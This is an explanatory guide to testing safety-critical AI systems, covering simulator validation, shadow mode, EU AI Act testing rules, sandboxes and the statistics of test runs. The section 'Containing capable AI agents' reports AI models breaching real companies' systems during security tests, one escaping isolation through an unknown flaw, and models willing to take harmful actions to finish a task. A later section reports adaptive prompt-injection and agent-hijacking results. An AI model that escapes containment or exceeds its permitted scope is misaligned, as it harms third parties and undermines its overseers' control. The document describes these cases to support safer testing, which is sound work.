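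Validation follows the same pattern in most fields. Engineers take a measured event, give the simulator the same starting conditions and compare the results. They then have to decide whether a difference is large. A standard from ASME, an American engineering society, does this by combining three sources of uncertainty:

u = √(u_n² + u_i² + u_m²)

Here u_n comes from the approximations in the calculation, u_i from the inputs and u_m from the measuring instruments. If the difference is much larger than u, the model is wrong. If it is smaller than u, the comparison is too coarse to reveal an error in the model.

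Suppose a power station fails and the grid's frequency falls from 50 to 49.74 hertz, while the simulator predicts a fall to 49.80. The real drop is 0.26 hertz and the simulated one 0.20, so the simulator understates the drop by 23%, even though the difference of 0.06 hertz is only 0.12% of the grid's frequency. With uncertainties of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.001 hertz, u is about 0.02 hertz, and the difference is three times as large. The simulator makes the grid look sturdier than it is, so a controller that passes in simulation might fail on the real grid.

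After correcting the model, the engineers need to test it on a different event, because it is easy to adjust a model until it fits one recording. They should also document the range of conditions their recordings cover, because a simulator that matches the grid on mild days may not match it during a heatwave.

Matching the physics is still not enough if the AI reacts to details that the engineers consider unimportant, such as the texture of a camera image. Running the same AI in the simulation and in the real world tests for this directly. Xuanlin Li, Kyle Hsu, Jiayuan Gu and colleagues did this with six versions of robot-control software in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). A robot arm tried to pick up a drink can 75 times with each version, and the researchers built a simulation that looked like the real room.

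| Control software | Success in reality | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of the way through training | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% |

The two sets of results have a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A developer could safely use this simulator to tell good versions from bad ones, but its scores are a poor basis for a pass mark. With a mark of 80%, three versions pass in reality and only one passes in the simulation. The gap between simulated and real results ranges from almost nothing to 21 percentage points, so applying a fixed correction would not help. This simulator was mostly too strict, but another might be too lenient.

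A provider can't produce such a table for a grid controller, because that would require blacking out a region 75 times. Instead, it has to combine recordings of past disturbances with tests on real equipment, and allow a margin above the pass mark for whatever gap remains.

### Real hardware and closed sites

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the grid is still a simulation but some of the equipment around it is real. Engineers connect a simulator that runs in real time to the AI's own computer, the operator's communication equipment and some protection relays, which disconnect faulty lines. The relays receive the same signals they would get from a real line.

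This set-up reveals problems with timing and communication. Suppose a line can survive an overload for 60 seconds. If measurements take 10 seconds to arrive, the AI takes 20 to decide and the control centre takes 40 to carry out the command, relief comes 10 seconds too late. Simpler simulations often apply commands instantly, so the same controller would pass.

A real-time simulator can cost several hundred thousand euros, and it can't run faster than real time, so simulating a thousand weeks would take 19 years. The team should therefore use it only for the critical minutes found in ordinary simulation. The team can move to the next stage once commands arrive in time and the grid stays safe after someone unplugs the AI mid-action.

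At a closed site, such as a laboratory grid or a test track, the machines are real too. They heat up, wear out and sometimes have wiring that differs from the drawings, so the team may find faults that nobody thought to model. Repairs and site hire limit the team to perhaps dozens of runs. The site's small scale also limits what it can reproduce. For example, a laboratory grid that supplies a few buildings has little of the heavy rotating machinery that steadies a national grid, so its frequency changes much faster.

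Because a closed site allows so few runs, it is best used to check the simulator's predictions. The team records the predictions before each run and compares them with the results afterwards. If the differences exceed the known uncertainty, the team should repair the simulator and repeat the earlier tests before using the controller where it could affect customers.

### Running beside the staff

In shadow mode, the AI receives live data and records what it would do, while staff run the grid as usual. The provider can see how the system handles maintenance work, odd data formats and the habits of control room staff. Hardware should limit the connection to one-way data flow, so that the AI physically cannot send a command. The main costs are the link, secure storage and the time experts spend reviewing cases where the AI's choices differ from the staff's.

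The AI's rate of agreement with the staff is a misleading score. In 1,000 five-minute intervals, the staff might act in 30 and leave the grid alone in the rest. If the AI also does nothing in those 970 intervals and chooses the same action as the staff in 10 of the 30, it agrees with them 98% of the time, even though it disagrees in two-thirds of the intervals when they acted. Experts have to judge those 20 disagreements one by one, because the staff may have been wrong.

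In shadow mode, as with recorded data, the grid follows the staff's decisions, so the team cannot observe the effects of the AI's choices. The team can partly fill this gap by loading the grid's state at the moment of disagreement into a validated simulator, carrying out the AI's choice and watching what follows. If staff cannot see the AI's advice, shadow mode also cannot show how they respond to it. Before live use, the experts should have explained every serious disagreement, and the provider should have fixed any AI errors that caused them.

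### Supervised live use

The AI, the staff and the public affect one another only in live use. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues reported on how nurses in Thai clinics were using a Google system that screens for diabetic eye disease. In the first six months the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to assess, partly because many clinics took the photographs in badly lit rooms. The model had performed very well on collected images, but no test on those images would have shown how the lighting affected the clinics' work.

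A live trial can begin by giving the system very little authority. The grid controller might first recommend actions that a dispatcher must confirm, then carry out a few easily reversed switching actions in one area during quiet hours. The provider should decide in advance which events would end the trial, such as any loss of supply or a second unexplained command.

A supervisor who watches a machine do well for hours will probably stop watching closely. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe was looking at a phone shortly before the crash. The trial team can test supervisors' attention by staging harmless faults without warning and timing how long they take to step in. If that takes 40 seconds and the grid can tolerate a wrong command for only 20, the trial needs an automatic cut-off. Supervised live trials are the most expensive form of testing because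 of salaries, insurance and the cost of any harm a mistake could do.

### The law on live tests

Most of the earlier steps fall outside the AI Act, which does not apply to testing before a system goes on the market, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This exemption does not cover real-world testing. The legal definition of real-world testing, quoted in *Article 60* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the amended Act, does not require anyone to act on the system's output. Shadow mode on live patient data may therefore count, so a provider should ask the authority first.

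Article 60, which covers tests outside a sandbox for systems under Annex III and Section A of Annex I, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The provider first writes a real-world testing plan covering the aims, methods, place, participants, duration and monitoring. It then sends the plan to the country's market surveillance authority, the body that polices products where the test will take place. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved where national law recognises silent approval, so a test could begin without any official having read the plan closely. Ethical review and other laws on testing, such as those for medical devices, still apply.

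The remaining conditions, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, another law firm's edition, shape the test itself:

- The provider registers the test under an EU-wide identification number. For critical infrastructure, including the grid controller, it does so at national level.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The provider can add six more by notifying the authority and explaining why.
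- The provider and any deployers sign an agreement on who does what, and both oversee the test through people with the right training and authority.
- The participants give informed consent, and those who are vulnerable because of age or disability receive suitable protection.
- People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions.

A provider from outside the EU needs a legal representative there, and data may leave the EU only with legal safeguards. The authority can inspect without notice. The provider must report any serious incident and either reduce the danger at once or suspend or end the test. The provider is liable for any damage under ordinary liability law.

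Under Article 61, people must consent before taking part in a test, after receiving clear information about its purpose, conditions, length and possible inconvenience. They must also be told how to ask for a decision to be reversed, whom to contact, and that they can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* adds that the consent must be dated and documented, and that the participant must receive a copy. Anyone who withdraws can demand that their personal data be deleted. For law enforcement, Article 60 allows tests without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible and the test has no negative effect on the people concerned.

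These rules suit tests of a recruitment tool better than tests in an emergency department or on a power grid. A patient who is struggling to breathe cannot weigh up an information sheet, and Article 61 contains no exception for emergencies. On a grid, it isn't clear whose consent the provider needs. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, which surely includes the dispatchers but perhaps not every household on the network. Reversing an action may also come too late, because a dispatcher who closes a breaker that the AI opened cannot undo the hour a hospital spent without power. The safest reading is that the AI controller may carry out only actions that staff can reverse before anyone is harmed, and should only advise on the rest.

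### Article 60a: vehicles, aircraft and machinery

National frameworks for real-world testing of products in Section B of Annex I must follow Article 60a, which is meant to let manufacturers check their systems against the Act's technical requirements.

Some terms are stricter than those in Article 60. The manufacturer and the authority must agree on the testing plan, so silence does not count as agreement. In exchange, the European Parliament and Council require the authorities and the bodies that run public infrastructure to remove practical obstacles, including procedural rules on access to that infrastructure.

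Article 60a otherwise has fewer requirements. It carries over the time limit, consent, oversight and liability, but not the EU-wide registration or the condition that people can reverse the system's outputs. The recitals do not explain why reversibility was left out, but it is probably because nobody can undo an emergency stop at 100 km/h. The framework must still ensure a high level of protection, so each state has to decide what replaces reversibility, which could plausibly be a closed lane, a speed limit or a remote stop button. Consent is also hard to obtain from people outside the vehicle, such as nearby cyclists, who cannot sign a form as passengers can.

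Tests under Article 60a must also comply with the law for the product concerned, but those requirements "shall not affect" the article to the extent necessary to make the test possible. The article therefore appears to prevail when the two conflict, though manufacturers would be unwise to rely on that reading without the agreement of the vehicle or aviation authority.

### Containing capable AI agents

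AI agents, which plan and carry out series of actions on a computer, can cause harm outside the test environment before any planned live trial. In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that models had reached real outside systems during security tests. Testers often lower a model's safeguards in these tests to measure what it can do.

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May. Irregular, an outside evaluator, had designed the exercise around a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and unintentionally left internet access open. Google said the model caused no damage and stopped once it determined that the companies were real, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

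Anthropic found similar cases when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Its models had compromised systems at three organisations, again in tests with Irregular, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). OpenAI's models reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They escaped from a closed environment through a previously unknown flaw, rather than through access left open by mistake, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that two outside testers had seen its models go beyond the intended boundaries.

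Checking the network settings would probably have prevented the Google cases and the three that Anthropic found, but not the escape to Hugging Face. The companies disagree about how far the models were to blame. Google did not consider the behaviour a sign of misalignment, meaning goals or conduct that the developer did not intend. Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and its models, which were willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task and may have explained away evidence that the systems were real. Its testers had told the models that they had no internet access, which made it easier to miss that the systems were real. Either way, test environments need barriers that work regardless of how the model interprets its situation.

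Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It paused its outside security tests, moved its riskiest internal ones to stronger isolation and added a monitor that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs. It now asks outside testers to:

- cut off the internet by default and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model look for weaknesses in the environment beforehand, under close human supervision;
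- confirm that the task is solvable, because models facing an impossible one tend to look for ways around it;
- state the permitted targets and actions as instructions, instead of describing the environment;
- monitor each run live and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

OpenAI also paused work and strengthened isolation, so that one breached component should not open a route to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. An alert is less protective than a block, since an agent can do a lot in an hour, but a monitor that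 blocks too readily would ruin many legitimate tests. Google said only that it had informed the three companies and worked with its testing partner on changes to the procedures. Irregular said it had fixed the known problems and added safeguards.

It is unclear how much European law helps. The European Commission says that providers of the most advanced models must control serious risks throughout a model's life, including during training. But Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal scholars disagree about how far the EU's enforcement powers reach before a model is on the market. Article 60 would have done little for the companies whose systems the models entered, because nobody had planned those runs as real-world tests.

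An agent that operates a simulated power grid needs the same precautions. The test copy should have no route to the real control network and should contain no working passwords or addresses of real substations. Before the first run, someone who did not set up the environment should try to reach outside systems from inside it.

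## Running the tests and deciding how many are enough

Suppose the AI controller for a regional power grid gets through 3,000 simulated storms without cutting off a customer. It might be excellent, but a controller that fails in 1 storm out of 2,000 would also get through all 3,000 about 22% of the time. A test team can't rule out luck completely, but it can work out in advance how many runs would make luck an unlikely explanation.

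### How much a clean record proves

If a system fails in a share p of all runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a large number of runs, n, produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean runs, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence level, it needs 2,995 clean runs.

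If one run fails, the team needs the chance of seeing at most one failure, which is (1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). Setting this to 5% with p at 1 in 1,000 gives about 4,740 runs. The same calculation works for larger numbers of failures:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a system with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
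| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 97% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 99% |

As the last column shows, a controller ten times better than required would still fail the shortest test about one time in four, so the extra runs may be worth paying for to the provider. But the team has to choose the row before testing starts. If it plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure and extends the series to 4,740, it gives the controller two chances to pass. A controller exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

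The X-ray tool's pass mark of 90% sensitivity works the same way. If the tool misses none of 29 patients with a collapsed lung, testers can be 95% confident that it meets the mark. But a tool that finds 95% of collapses would pass that test only 23% of the time. With 200 patients and up to 12 misses allowed, it would pass about 80% of the time. Finding 200 suitable patients for each scenario may well cost more than hiring the facility.

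For very rare events, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no worse than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12 and a half years of driving day and night. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) gives a similar estimate, of decades or hundreds of millions of miles, for covering the full range of situations a car may encounter.

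### When 3,000 runs are worth 441

The formula assumes that each run independently samples the situations the system will face, which is rarely true of simulated runs. A team might write 100 storm scenarios and run 30 variants of each, with slightly different winds or starting times. If the controller copes with one variant, it will probably cope with most of the others, so extra variants add less information than new storms would.

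Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Leslie Kish set out in the 1960s:

effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of variants per scenario, and r is the correlation between results within a scenario, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. With 30 variants and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 6.8, so 3,000 runs give about as much information as 441 independent runs. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%, so a team should report a limit of roughly 1 in 150 rather than 1 in 1,000.

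Adding more variants of each scenario hardly helps. With 300 per scenario, the team would have 30,000 runs, equivalent to 493 independent runs. With 100 scenarios, the equivalent could never exceed 500, however many variants the team added. Spreading the original 3,000 runs over 1,000 scenarios, with three variants each, would be equivalent to 2,143 independent runs. Writing new scenarios is therefore more useful than running more variants, at least once each scenario has a few.

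The value of r is hard to estimate if no run failed, because the pass and fail results then contain no information about it. The team can estimate it from a continuous measure, such as the highest load on any line, or from an earlier version of the controller that did fail. Both estimates are rough, so it makes sense to report the limit for several values of r. At r = 0.5, for example, the limit would be 1.5%.

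The American standards institute NIST similarly explains in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) that a language model's score for all questions of a certain type needs a wider margin of error than its score on one fixed set, because another set might have been harder. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly in general. Likewise, a team may know precisely how a controller does in the 100 storm scenarios and still know little about how it will do in the next storm.

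### Making rare failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous situations more frequent in the test than in reality. Testers draw each situation x from an altered distribution q instead of the real distribution P, and use a weight to undo the exaggeration:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ w(x) × f(x), where w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

The sum covers all n runs, and f(x) is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose two important lines fail together on 1 day in 10,000, and the team simulates this double failure on 1 day in 10. Each simulated day with the double failure gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If the team simulates 1,000 days, about 100 will have the double failure. If 20 of those end in a blackout, the estimated rate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one blackout in 50,000 days. Ordinary simulation would need about a million days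 to produce 20 blackouts.

For a car, the "situation" is everything the surrounding traffic does. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make dangerous manoeuvres by that traffic more frequent. At each moment, the software lists the manoeuvres that every nearby car could make, multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre by the probability that it would cause a crash, and adds up the products for each car. It then makes dangerous manoeuvres more frequent for the car with the highest total, while the other cars drive normally. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios P/q over all its moments.

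*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tried this on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the Mcity proving ground. The system drove about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours, and its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. The comparison is reasonable because the simulated human drivers crashed about as often as real drivers in Michigan, at 2.93 and 3.00 crashes per million miles respectively.

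Liu and colleagues say the method speeds up testing by orders of magnitude, but Autoware was a poor test of that because a car that crashes every 330 miles would crash often in ordinary simulation too. The method would matter far more for a car close to the human rate of one crash in about 330,000 miles. The team also gave the software the true positions of other road users, so the crash rate doesn't reflect any errors it would make in perceiving them.

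Importance sampling can also go wrong without any visible sign. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses an artificial problem with three separate failure regions. One method missed the third, so its estimate was biased. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a related problem for language models, in which a failure that the altered distribution makes too rare can get an enormous weight.

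In the grid example, suppose hot, windless days make up 5% of the real year but only 0.1% of the simulated days. The team would expect one such day in its 1,000 simulated days, with a weight of 50. A blackout on that day would change the estimate from one in 50,000 days to about one in 20. The test report should therefore list the largest weights. Drawing a tenth of the runs from the real distribution would keep every weight at or below 10.

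### Searching for failures

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish estimating how often a system fails from finding any failure and from finding the most likely one. For the last two aims, a testing team does not need weights and can search for failures more aggressively.

Adaptive stress testing trains a second AI system, by trial and error, to disturb the system under test until it fails. The second system earns more reward for disturbances that are likely in reality. Sitorus and colleagues use the method on ships. Their software steers several vessels into the path of a ship with a collision-avoidance system, and loses reward if those vessels turn abruptly, which real vessels seldom do. The method needs no access to the inner workings of the ship's systems, so suppliers can keep their code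 secret.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of adaptive stress testing with ordinary simulation. The study tested a commercial truck-driving system from Torc Robotics, which supported the work. In the simulation, a car cut in ahead of the truck while errors distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. With random errors, 2,000 runs produced no collision, so by the rule above the failure rate is below 0.15% for errors of that size. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.

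The 94.6% measures how well the search works, not how dangerous the truck is. The errors that caused these collisions were very improbable, and Warner and colleagues found only three patterns when they grouped the errors by shape. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that counting failures without allowing for similar scenarios biases an evaluation, and on that view the search found about three problems rather than hundreds.

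Warner and colleagues also tried a search that starts with random errors, keeps the 30% of runs in which the truck came closest to the car, trains a generative model to produce similar errors, and repeats the process. After 1,000 training runs, it caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the errors were more varied and far more plausible. The truck's brakes could not have prevented four of the collisions, but better planning might have avoided the other five. Finding each collision cost about 52 cents in computing, compared with 2 cents for adaptive stress testing, so a provider can afford to use both methods.

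| Method | System | Runs | Result | Gives a failure rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Liu and colleagues) | Autoware.Universe | About 3,500 laps | 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles | Yes |
| Ordinary simulation (Warner and colleagues) | Torc truck software | 2,000 | No collisions | Only an upper limit |
| Adaptive stress testing (Warner and colleagues) | Torc truck software | 1,000 in training, 300 in evaluation | Collisions in 94.6% of evaluation runs | No |
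| Search guided by earlier runs (Warner and colleagues) | Torc truck software | 1,000 in training, 300 in evaluation | Nine collisions in evaluation | No |

Near misses are another good starting point for new tests. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes software that finds moments in failure-free drives when the car almost failed, then reruns them with small changes. Many of the reruns ended in failure. If a team has neither failures nor near misses, *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) suggests spreading new tests evenly and far from cases the system has already passed, on the assumption that both passes and failures tend to cluster.

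That assumption is harmless in a search but risky as evidence of safety. Liu and colleagues certify individual driving skills partly by assuming that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. Yet in their simulation, Autoware got stuck in a roundabout only when another car was in one particular position, a fault its developers then fixed. Autoware passed all 36 cut-in cases, but without the assumption, those passes would show only that it fails in fewer than 8% of cut-ins, even if the team had drawn the cases at random.

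It seems best to search for failures first, fix the ones found, and then estimate the failure rate on cases not used in the search.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a system against a fixed list of known attacks tends to make it look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt their methods to its weaknesses.

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent carried out office tasks while reading data with malicious instructions hidden in it. The strongest existing attack worked in 11% of cases. Red teamers, who attack systems to test them, then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best of these worked in 81% of cases. Using held-back tasks showed that the attack worked beyond the examples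 used to develop it.

That model is now two years old, but newer defences show similar gaps. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers used pop-ups on web pages to take over an AI agent. Against a defence called SnapGuard, fixed attacks succeeded 15.9% of the time and adaptive ones 80.6%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap when it compared the strongest attacks of each type on one small model. Average success rates across defences were 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

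The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. When CAISI tried five kinds of attack 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had been independent, with a 57% chance of success, practically all the attacks would have worked within 25 tries. Some attacks probably kept failing for the same reason each time. Variants of one storm are correlated in the same way, so 30 of them provide less evidence than 30 different storms.

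Testers can easily rerun an automated attacker after every repair, but a weak one can make a system seem safer than it is. The automated attacker in *AutoDojo* (2026) sometimes did worse than a fixed attack. *AutoDojo* therefore takes the more successful attack's result for each target as the least that a real attacker could achieve, which is a sensible rule for any facility.

People still find many attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would usually have a harder time, because participants knew which harmful action to aim for and could see the agent's conversation.

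The more worrying result for anyone planning a test is that successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts until the end of the competition. A competition half as long would have found about half as many, and nothing suggests that a longer one would have run out. Hostile testing therefore has no natural end, so the team has to set a budget in advance, covering the number of testers, their hours, their attempts and their knowledge of the system, and report the success rate with that budget. For the grid controller, this might mean giving two specialists who know how it filters sensor readings ten days to devise false readings.

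### Stopping, repairing and retesting

Before the first run that counts, the team should write down how many runs it will make, how many failures it will allow and which events will end the series early. If the tests involve real equipment or people, one dangerous failure should end the series. In simulation, the team can continue after the controller has failed, because the remaining runs may reveal other faults that the developers can fix at the same time.

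After a repair, the team should rerun the failed case and close variations of it. If the controller passes, the repair works on those cases, but the team still learns little about the overall failure rate, because the developers designed the repair around the failed case. The change may also have broken something that used to work. The team therefore has to restart the count at zero, and the controller has to complete a full series of tests on storms that its developers have never seen.

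Even with fresh cases for each series, a provider that can retest as often as it likes may eventually pass by chance. A controller with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of completing a series of 2,995 runs without a failure. If repairs between series don't change that rate, its chance of passing at least once is 23% after five series and more than half after 14. The team can prevent this by agreeing on the number of series in advance and dividing the 5% chance of a wrongful pass among them. With two series, each would need 3,688 runs without a failure.

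New test cases are much easier to get in a simulator than in a hospital. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, notes that good test datasets are hard to collect and that manufacturers want to reuse them. Suppose a provider tries 20 versions of the X-ray tool on the same 200 collapsed lungs. If every version really detects 90% of collapsed lungs but they miss different patients, the best will score about 94% by luck alone.

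A facility can limit the damage by dividing its images into sealed batches before the first test and opening one for each test series. The evaluation programme NIST launched in July 2026 takes a similar approach by keeping test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Enforcing any of these rules requires a complete log. Annex IV of the AI Act (European Commission online edition) requires the technical documentation to include test logs and signed reports. A useful log records the software version, the scenario and variant, the random seed (the number needed to repeat a simulated run exactly), the result and the reason for discarding any run.

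Discarded runs can hide failures. Suppose a team reports 3,000 clean runs but left out another 30 because "the simulator crashed". If the controller caused three of those crashes, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.26%, not 0.1%. The team should define valid reasons for discarding a run before testing and count every unexplained discard as a failure.

The pass mark must also stay as the plan set it. Suppose the plan allowed one failure in 4,740 runs and the controller had two. The controller fails, because the upper limit on its failure rate is now 0.13%, above the permitted 0.1%, even though the observed rate is only 0.04%. Even if the provider is right that the plan was too strict, a new pass mark can apply only to a new series with new cases.

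## Going through a sandbox under the EU AI Act, step by step

A provider can run its test programme alone or with a competent authority in an AI regulatory sandbox. Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act set the framework for these sandboxes. The European Commission adopted the detailed rules on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, which was published in the Official Journal the next day. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian website about EU law, reproduces the final recitals.

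The European Commission published a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), in December 2025. The final recitals differ from it on fees, selection and several other points. Some procedural details in this section, such as the deadline for the exit report, come from the draft's articles, so providers should check them against the final articles before relying on them.

Suppose the X-ray tool for detecting collapsed lungs comes from a company with 30 employees and €5 million in annual sales. The tool is a medical device that a notified body must assess, and the company has never tried it in a working emergency department.

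### Applying for a place

Any provider of a system covered by the AI Act can apply, including public bodies. Under the draft, the system must not yet be on the market or in use, unless the provider is about to modify it substantially. A hospital that only wants to use the X-ray tool is a deployer, so it can't apply alone, but it can join the company's application as a partner. The company should arrange this early because it will need a ward for its live trial.

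An authority may receive more eligible applications than it can supervise. The draft listed five criteria for choosing between them: the need for a sandbox, how much others could learn from the project, its benefit to the public, its maturity and economic viability, and how innovative the system is. The final recitals explain these criteria in ways that help makers of safety-critical systems. Applicants can now cite the lack of a suitable test environment as a reason for needing a sandbox. They can also present a new safety measure as an innovation, while the draft's recitals mentioned only new technology and new uses. Hospitals can already buy AI tools that detect collapsed lungs, so this company might struggle to present its model as new, but it could point to a new method that warns doctors when images come from an unfamiliar scanner.

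The criteria do not include how severe the harm from a system could be, and neither did those of the French competition for free TEF places. Because the criteria emphasise learning, they favour the first X-ray tool over the fifth, although the fifth might be more dangerous. Authorities may add criteria that are reasonable, proportionate and justified, and severity of harm would be a sensible addition. They may also concentrate on certain sectors for a time, so a company should check the current priorities before it applies.

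According to *Article 58* in the European Commission's online edition, the authority has three months from the application to announce its decision. A rejected applicant can appeal under national law. According to the final recitals, the appeal procedure should include the right to be heard, access to the file and reasons for the decision.

SMEs normally pay nothing. The final recitals extend this to public bodies, such as a university hospital that develops its own software. Authorities may charge everyone else, but only their actual costs. Even an SME may have to pay exceptional costs, which the draft defined as costs the authority could not reasonably expect from the sandbox plan. The X-ray company might have to pay these if its trial grew from one hospital to five, but the authority would have to warn it in advance.

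Unlike a discount at a TEF, a free sandbox place usually shouldn't count towards a company's state-aid limit, because the authority's guidance and supervision are typically non-economic activities. A TEF has its own price list, so if the project includes a week at one, the company should find out who will pay.

The company could also apply in another country. Marcelin warns that authorities may have very different resources, and that providers might deliberately choose a less stringent sandbox. The rules give them more reason to do so, because other member states are supposed to recognise the results. To limit these differences, the Commission has told authorities to apply common criteria and the templates of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states. Authorities may change a template only where strictly necessary, whereas the draft only required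 them to take the templates into account. Common templates may make a lenient sandbox easier to spot, but a small authority could still lack engineers who can test X-ray software.

### Agreeing on the sandbox plan

After selecting a project, the authority agrees on a sandbox plan with the provider. The draft required seven elements, shown here with illustrative entries for the X-ray tool:

| Element | Entry for the X-ray tool |
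|---|---|
| Applicant and system | The company; a named software version for use on adults |
| Timeline and end date | 2 December 2027 to 2 June 2028 |
| Objectives and scope | Performance with patients lying down and unfamiliar scanners; doctors' reliance on the tool |
| Legal requirements examined | AI Act rules on risk management, human oversight and accuracy; data protection law |
| Personal data | Yes, X-rays and CT scans; the data protection authority takes part |
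| Safeguards and incident procedure | A radiologist reads every image; the company reports problems within a day |
| Real-world testing plan, if any | Eight weeks in one emergency department |

The draft's seven elements do not include metrics or pass marks, although the legal definition of a sandbox plan, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI*, includes the methodology. A plan could therefore meet the draft's minimum without stating how many collapsed lungs the tool has to find. The company should add its scenarios, pass marks, number of cases and permitted number of retests, so that it can use the agreed plan to prove when it set them. The two sides can later agree to change the plan.

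The company also has to mark confidential information in the plan. Under the draft, the authority could presume it may disclose anything the company has not marked. If the test site keeps some images secret from the company, the plan should say only what kind of images they are.

The July 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council simplifies real-world testing by making the testing plan part of the sandbox plan. Makers of Section B products, such as cars and machines, can test high-risk AI in the real world within a sandbox only once the law for their product includes the AI Act's requirements.

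### Involving other authorities and test sites

The X-ray tool processes patient data, so the authority that runs the sandbox must involve the data protection authority, which supervises that part of the project. It must also involve other authorities whose responsibilities the project affects, including those that provide access to data. The authority for medical devices should also take part in any live trial of such a device.

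Data protection authorities check whether a participant may reuse personal data collected for another purpose. Article 59 of the Act allows this if the AI system serves a substantial public interest in an area such as health or critical infrastructure. The participant must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the personal data in an isolated environment, and delete them at the end. The processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data are used. The company could therefore use this rule to run its tool on old X-rays, but not to justify a live trial in which the tool's flags change how soon a patient gets treatment.

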